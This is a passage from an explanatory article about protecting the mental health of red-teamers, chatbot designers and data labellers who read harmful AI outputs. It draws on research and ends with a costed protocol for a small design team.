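The advice on recruitment responds to workers who misjudged the job, including one who expected it to be really easy. The advice on tools and wellness reflects how much people differ in what helps them. One interviewee looked at images unaltered to understand their context, while another needed a black-and-white filter. One felt that therapy sessions at work were a waste because they couldn't bring up problems from outside work. Another liked group therapy because colleagues turned out to have had the same experiences.

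Retention involves both workers' careers and their wish to know that their work did some good. Some wanted to know how many children they had helped save, for example, but that information was often too sensitive to share.

Survey respondents also rated the usefulness of various tools and ways of coping. Out of 5, disconnecting scored 4.1, while professional support, journalling and distracting activities each scored 3.9. The highest-rated tools were controls for the speed of video and audio, which don't help people who read text. Automatic warnings scored 3.9, although experiments have found that warnings don't reduce distress. The ratings are a good reason to offer people what they find useful, but they don't show whether it protects them from harm.

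Zhang and colleagues then presented the framework to 14 people in two one-hour online workshops. Three called themselves content designers, a title usually given to people who write the words in a product. The study doesn't separate their comments from those of the moderators, labellers and managers, so it can't show whether designers would want something different.

The participants proposed no new recommendations. Most of their comments concerned what would go wrong in practice, and Zhang and colleagues revised their advice to match:

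- Training had looked like something for new recruits. One participant wanted it to continue as the content changed, so the final version includes ongoing training.
- Another participant said they would probably skip career events, even useful ones, because the time would come out of their assigned production hours. The revised advice sets aside working time for career development at least once a month.
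- Faulty tools add to the strain, because people have to meet their production hours while looking at gruesome content. Zhang and colleagues now also want companies to give engineers time to fix the tools.
- Flexible support could leave workers to organise it themselves. The revised advice asks companies to say who is responsible for what, down to who supplies the craft materials.
- One participant expected group activities to become "mundane" and wanted time alone, so team events should be optional and varied.

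These objections are more useful than the framework's examples because they show how easily a production target can cancel out a benefit. A craft table costs very little, but workers who are behind on their hours won't use it. The workshops are weak evidence for the framework, since participants had only about half an hour to comment on a ready-made list. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no organisation had tested the recommendations in practice.

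The advice on recruitment is the easiest to apply to designers. A job advert for a chatbot designer could include one sentence warning that the work involves reading offensive replies. Such warnings aren't routine even in content work, where one workshop participant called their own team's current advert "absurdly vague".

### Safeguards borrowed from other professions

Pendse and colleagues looked for professions that share some part of a red-teamer's job. Actors play villains, therapists spend their days thinking about harm, conflict photographers document it, and content moderators repeatedly review harmful material. Each profession has its own ways of coping, which a red team could adapt.

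Actors use a routine called de-roling to help them leave a character behind after a performance. Some think of the character as a separate person, or use a separate room so they can physically walk away from the role. A red-teamer at home could use a separate computer profile and alias for attacks, then log out at the end. Actors also debrief by talking with others about how the role felt. A red team's debriefing would cover how people felt when an attack succeeded, as well as how they carried out the attack.

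Pendse and colleagues suggest that testers from different companies could debrief together, because confidentiality agreements cover the faults they find but may not cover their feelings. A worker would be wise to get written confirmation first that such conversations are allowed. Testers would also find it hard to explain why an attack upset them without saying what the model wrote.

De-roling makes sense if the harm comes from confusing oneself with the role, but Pendse and colleagues report no trial of it, even among actors. Most designers would seldom need it unless they had spent an afternoon writing prompts in the voice of a user in despair.

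The advice taken from therapists and social workers concerns variety and meaning in the work. Social workers can lose compassion when their cases are all alike and use only some of their skills, so researchers have advised managers to give each person a mix of cases. Red-team leaders could vary assignments in the same way. This relieves monotony more than distress, though, since a week divided between self-harm, racism and torture is varied but still upsetting. Testers would probably prefer a mix that includes milder topics, such as shoplifting, or ordinary customer questions.

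Pendse and colleagues suggest that testers give the work meaning by thinking of it as part of a wider effort to keep users safe, or as a form of playfulness instead of a sign of bad character. This may well help people who are ashamed of being good at the job.

Conflict photographers sometimes treat upsetting images like radiation, where harm depends on the dose, and monitor their own exposure. They write a personal procedure based on how stress usually affects their behaviour, emotions, beliefs and body. The signs vary by person and might include drinking more, missing deadlines, becoming tearful, doubting the point of journalism or feeling sick. When the signs appear, they cut back their exposure. Before starting, they talk to someone who has seen similar material and imagine themselves coping well. Some also picture themselves putting on a raincoat, or picture bulletproof glass in front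 of the screen.

The comparison with radiation is only partly apt. Hospitals use known limits to restrict their staff's exposure in advance, but nobody has established a safe dose of hateful text. The personal signs appear only once someone is already under strain, but they are still worth knowing because they are specific to the person and easy to write down.

Newsrooms have also appointed staff to notice distress and direct people to help. This is useful in a culture where people hide their distress. One photojournalist, for instance, spoke only of feeling "the bone of reality" beneath the bravado. Pendse and colleagues propose hiring current or former red-teamers for this role because they would recognise the jargon and jokes.

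Moderators have found ways to make material easier to bear, such as shrinking an image or turning off the sound. Someone testing a voice chatbot can't turn off the sound, but they could read a transcript first. Pendse and colleagues also suggest paying current and former content moderators to give red-teamers peer support, and offering journalling exercises to people who would rather not talk. Surveys of moderators support talking to colleagues. Most of the other measures are borrowed from content moderation by analogy, which is weaker for designers than for red-teamers.

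### What companies and unions propose

Pendse and colleagues report that OpenAI's published approach to outside red-teamers emphasises "mental health resources, fair compensation, and informed consent". These testers are typically given a subject and paid to complete a project on it. Pendse and colleagues point out that this arrangement attracts a wider range of people but leaves many of them without an employee's mental health benefits. Any help that ends with the project would also miss symptoms that appear later.

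AI companies haven't always offered fair pay to the outside experts who test their models. More than 50 experts helped OpenAI test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Gillespie and colleagues say that AI companies tend to repay outside experts with prestige, credit to use the models or job opportunities rather than money.

Gillespie and colleagues also list the safeguards that red-teaming organisers have suggested: warnings, permission to opt out, encouragement to take breaks, mood checks and a choice of topics. Anthropic offered its crowdworkers similar safeguards in 2022. The list contains nothing about employment, and volunteers and crowdworkers depend on whatever the organisers are willing to provide.

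Workers' organisations, such as Kenya's Data Labelers Association, focus first on pay and contract terms. Pendse and colleagues suggest a body for red-teamers modelled on SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. It could bargain for a minimum of paid debriefing time and provide health insurance to people who move between contracts.

SAG-AFTRA's members qualify for insurance by earning about $27,540 or by working more than 106 days. The typical worker in the American survey of data workers earned $22,620 a year, too little to qualify by earnings, but someone working most weeks would easily have enough days. A union for testers would therefore be wise to count days as well as earnings.

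### What researchers say they do

Researchers who study harmful text have had guidance since at least 2022, when Kirk, Birhane and colleagues published *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*. The paper distinguishes harmful text that researchers seek out from harmful text they come across while working on something else. Most of a designer's exposure is of the second kind, which is easy to overlook when planning.

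Papers that introduce new datasets now often describe how the researchers protected the people who labelled the data. Three from 2026 illustrate the range. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether chatbots give unsafe or culturally offensive advice in six Asian countries and territories. In *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 104 people judged ambiguous hateful posts. In *Directed Social Regard* (Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026), four workers hired part-time for eight weeks scored the attitudes expressed in social media posts and news comments, some of them toxic.

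A dash in the table means that the paper's account of the labelling doesn't mention the safeguard.

| Who did the labelling | Opt-out | Exposure cap | Rotation | Counselling | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues: workers at Welo Data | Yes | Managed hours, no figure | – | Confidential help at any hour | – |
| The same: workers at DesiCrew | Informed consent | Screen-time limits, no figure | Yes | In-house counsellors and insured care | – |
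| The same: volunteers in Taiwan | Yes | – | – | None | – |
| The same: volunteers in Pakistan and Bangladesh | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Munir and colleagues: online participants | Yes | Ten posts each | – | – | – |
| Friedman and colleagues: part-time workers | Consent form | About 20 hours' work a week | – | – | Yes, about the labelling |

The biggest contrast in support was within a single project, where Parrish and colleagues' paid workers could see a counsellor while the volunteers mainly had the researchers to turn to. The volunteers' material wasn't necessarily milder, as the Bangladeshi set included self-harm, sexual content and violence. The volunteers were warned and could take breaks, and the Pakistani team had about a week to finish without rushing. One of the three people on that team also co-wrote the paper. Product teams could easily make the same mistake by arranging support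 for the contractors who label outputs and forgetting the designers who read them.

Friedman and colleagues held group discussions to agree on definitions and work through hard cases. The discussions may also have given people a chance to say that a post was horrible, though that wasn't their purpose. The researchers obtained two ethics approvals because of the possible risk to mental health.

None of these accounts gives figures for how many people withdrew, saw a counsellor or became distressed. "Strict" screen-time limits are hard to copy or check without a number. The accounts are useful for comparing what researchers and their suppliers consider respectable, but they are not evidence that the safeguards helped anyone.

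Zaghouani (2026), in *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, looks back on 20 years of creating language datasets and recommends a daily limit on harmful content, a clear way to opt out, mental health resources, and spreading difficult tasks across a team. Zaghouani found that social problems, including how to get sensitive labelling done without harming anyone, slowed the work more than the complexities of Arabic did. For research on mental health, Zaghouani also wants an ethics board to approve plans for labellers' wellbeing before labelling begins. A product team, which has no ethics board, could have someone outside the team read its plan.

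### Whether targeted groups should do the reading

Several of these protocols conflict with testing a product well. Research by Weidinger and colleagues suggests that people from a targeted group may catch insults that others miss, but these people are also the ones being insulted.

The argument for including diverse testers is that leaving them out moves the harm to users. Gillespie and colleagues recall that early social media companies relied on their own engineers to judge content and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. They also cite the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury, who considers diverse testers essential on subjects such as race and gender.

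Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become "transactional, extractive, and exploitative". An employee may also find it awkward to refuse such a request when everyone knows why the manager asked.

The experiment by Munir and colleagues makes the benefit look less certain. They chose half of the participants for direct experience of the subject, such as migration or belonging to a religious minority. These participants rated the posts as more relevant to their lives than the others did (3.38 against 2.97 out of 5), but not as significantly more harmful.

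Participants who first had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own experiences rated the posts as more harmful than the other participants did (3.12 compared with 2.78 out of 5), and agreed with one another less. The conversation made the posts feel more relevant to people with and without direct experience, and the increase was larger for those without. A few minutes' reflection might help colleagues outside a targeted group notice more, which would reduce the burden on people in the group.

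Munir and colleagues wrote the 30 posts to be ambiguous, so a higher rating isn't necessarily a more accurate one. The conversation also took emotional effort from participants, several of whom described discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status. The researchers limited it to five exchanges and didn't press people who said little about sensitive subjects, but they didn't measure distress. They say anyone who uses the method widely should count the emotional effort as a burden on the workers.

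People who favour inclusion can argue that adults should decide for themselves, and that most participants in the Korean experiment wanted more time. That is a good reason to invite people, but not to assign them. A team can also draw on their knowledge less often. For example, a willing Muslim designer could explain once which phrases are insulting and why. Colleagues could then look for those phrases and bring back only the unclear cases. This would miss some new insults, so the designer might still choose to read a sample.

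### Coping advice and working conditions

Protocols can also shift responsibility onto the people they are meant to protect. Workers do the journalling, imagine the raincoat and watch for warning signs themselves, and a company can recommend these practices without changing contracts, quotas or health plans.

Pendse and colleagues defend individual advice, such as journalling, because reform is slow and people are upset now. They don't offer it as a substitute for reform, and they repeatedly identify insecure contracts, poor health cover and enforced silence as obstacles to safe work. One moderator they mention lacked the insurance to pay for a psychiatrist and had to ask colleagues with full-time jobs for the money.

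Employers may also have a reason not to monitor workers' wellbeing closely. Gillespie and colleagues note that bad results increase the employer's legal risk, and that monitoring can turn into surveillance. They worry that automating much of red-teaming would make the remaining testers less visible and divert money from their support.

Better working conditions can't prevent all the harm either. Selinger and Leong had other careers but still expected the dead face to stay with them. Someone with a permanent contract can still have an image stuck in their mind, and may be glad of a technique to try that evening.

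Hours, pay and health cover need to come before guidance on warning signs. A photographer's list of such signs is useful only if the person who notices them can stop, and someone who loses pay by stopping will probably carry on. Calling the work a mission may comfort someone who has chosen to do it, but it also makes refusing feel like letting users down.

Pendse and colleagues add a business argument. Red-teaming depends on creativity, which lasting stress can reduce, so looking after testers might also help them find more faults. They present this as something to test. Relying on this argument to justify protection would be risky, because a study might find that miserable testers are just as productive, and they would still deserve protection.

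### A protocol for a five-person design team

Suppose that five designers test a text chatbot over two weeks. As in the earlier illustration, each has 800 outputs to read and 3% of them are harmful:

5 × 800 = 4,000 outputs

4,000 × 0.03 = 120 harmful outputs

If everyone reads their own share, each designer reads 24 harmful outputs in ten working days. That is two or three a day, and the designer cannot predict when one will appear.

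Now suppose that a filter checks everything first, with the same made-up accuracy as before. It catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the 3,880 harmless ones:

flagged: 108 harmful + 194 harmless = 302

missed: 12 harmful

At a minute each, the 302 flagged outputs take about five hours to read. The team can divide them into ten half-hour sessions, one each working day, so that each designer does one session a week. A designer then reads about 11 harmful outputs in a session they have prepared for, and comes across about one more unexpectedly during the week.

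The team still reads all 120, but most of each person's exposure is now weekly instead of daily. In Spence and DeMarco's company survey, only daily exposure was associated with clearly higher distress. That correlation doesn't show that daily exposure caused the distress, and nobody has compared reading 11 bad outputs in one sitting with reading two a day.

The table sets out the full protocol. "Tested" means that someone has run an experiment on the measure, not that it worked.

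| Stage | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Tell everyone in writing what kinds of material may appear | Tested: warnings don't reduce distress, but they let people decline |
| Before | Let people swap any subject without giving a reason | Supported by surveys: Anthropic's reviewers could skip conversations and reported little upset |
| Before | Reduce other work to make room, and arrange a confidential outside counsellor | Supported by surveys: moderators with mental health services available were less distressed |
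| Before | Have each person privately note their own signs of stress | Borrowed by analogy from conflict photographers |
| During | Filter first, then give each person one flagged session a week | Supported by surveys, which link daily exposure to distress |
| During | Show the original wording | Tested: softening insults slowed readers down and didn't clearly improve their mood |
| During | Mix the subjects in each session | Borrowed by analogy from social workers |
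| During | Have a colleague free to talk afterwards, and ask before sharing details | Supported by surveys of moderators |
| During | Encourage breaks at any time | Supported by surveys: moderators' answers about colleagues, feedback and breaks predicted distress better than exposure did |
| During | Use a separate account to write as a troubled or hostile user, then log out | Borrowed by analogy from actors |
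| After | Tell the team which faults it helped to fix | Supported by surveys, in the same answers about feedback |
| After | Have each person check their signs again a week later | Borrowed by analogy from trauma-film experiments, which follow volunteers for a week |

This would take only 15 of the team's 400 hours over the two weeks, or just under 4%, plus the counsellor's fee. A 15-minute talk between the reader and a colleague after every session would take five hours of staff time, and one-hour meetings of all five designers at the start and end would take the other ten. A freelancer on the team should be paid for the whole session even if they stop halfway.

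Privacy is harder to arrange in a team of five. If one designer always declines the dieting prompts, the others will soon guess why. It helps if people can also swap prompts for trivial reasons, such as boredom with a subject, because then a swap reveals nothing. People should keep their own notes on stress, since even an anonymous average of five people can expose an individual's answer. Readers should also sit where nobody can see their screen. One worker interviewed for AURA disliked walking past colleagues' desks because of what was on their monitors.

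Some stereotypes show up only across many outputs. To find them, the team can have a model compare all the outputs and summarise the differences. The designers then decide together what to fix, instead of leaving the decision to those who belong to the stereotyped group.

The team also needs to agree in advance when to stop. Anyone who has nightmares or can't get an image out of their mind should leave the flagged sessions without losing pay, and be able to see the counsellor. The whole team should pause if the filter does much worse than expected. At the assumed rates, the designers would see about six unflagged harmful outputs in the first week. If they see 30, they are again being surprised every day, and someone needs to fix the filter before they read any more.
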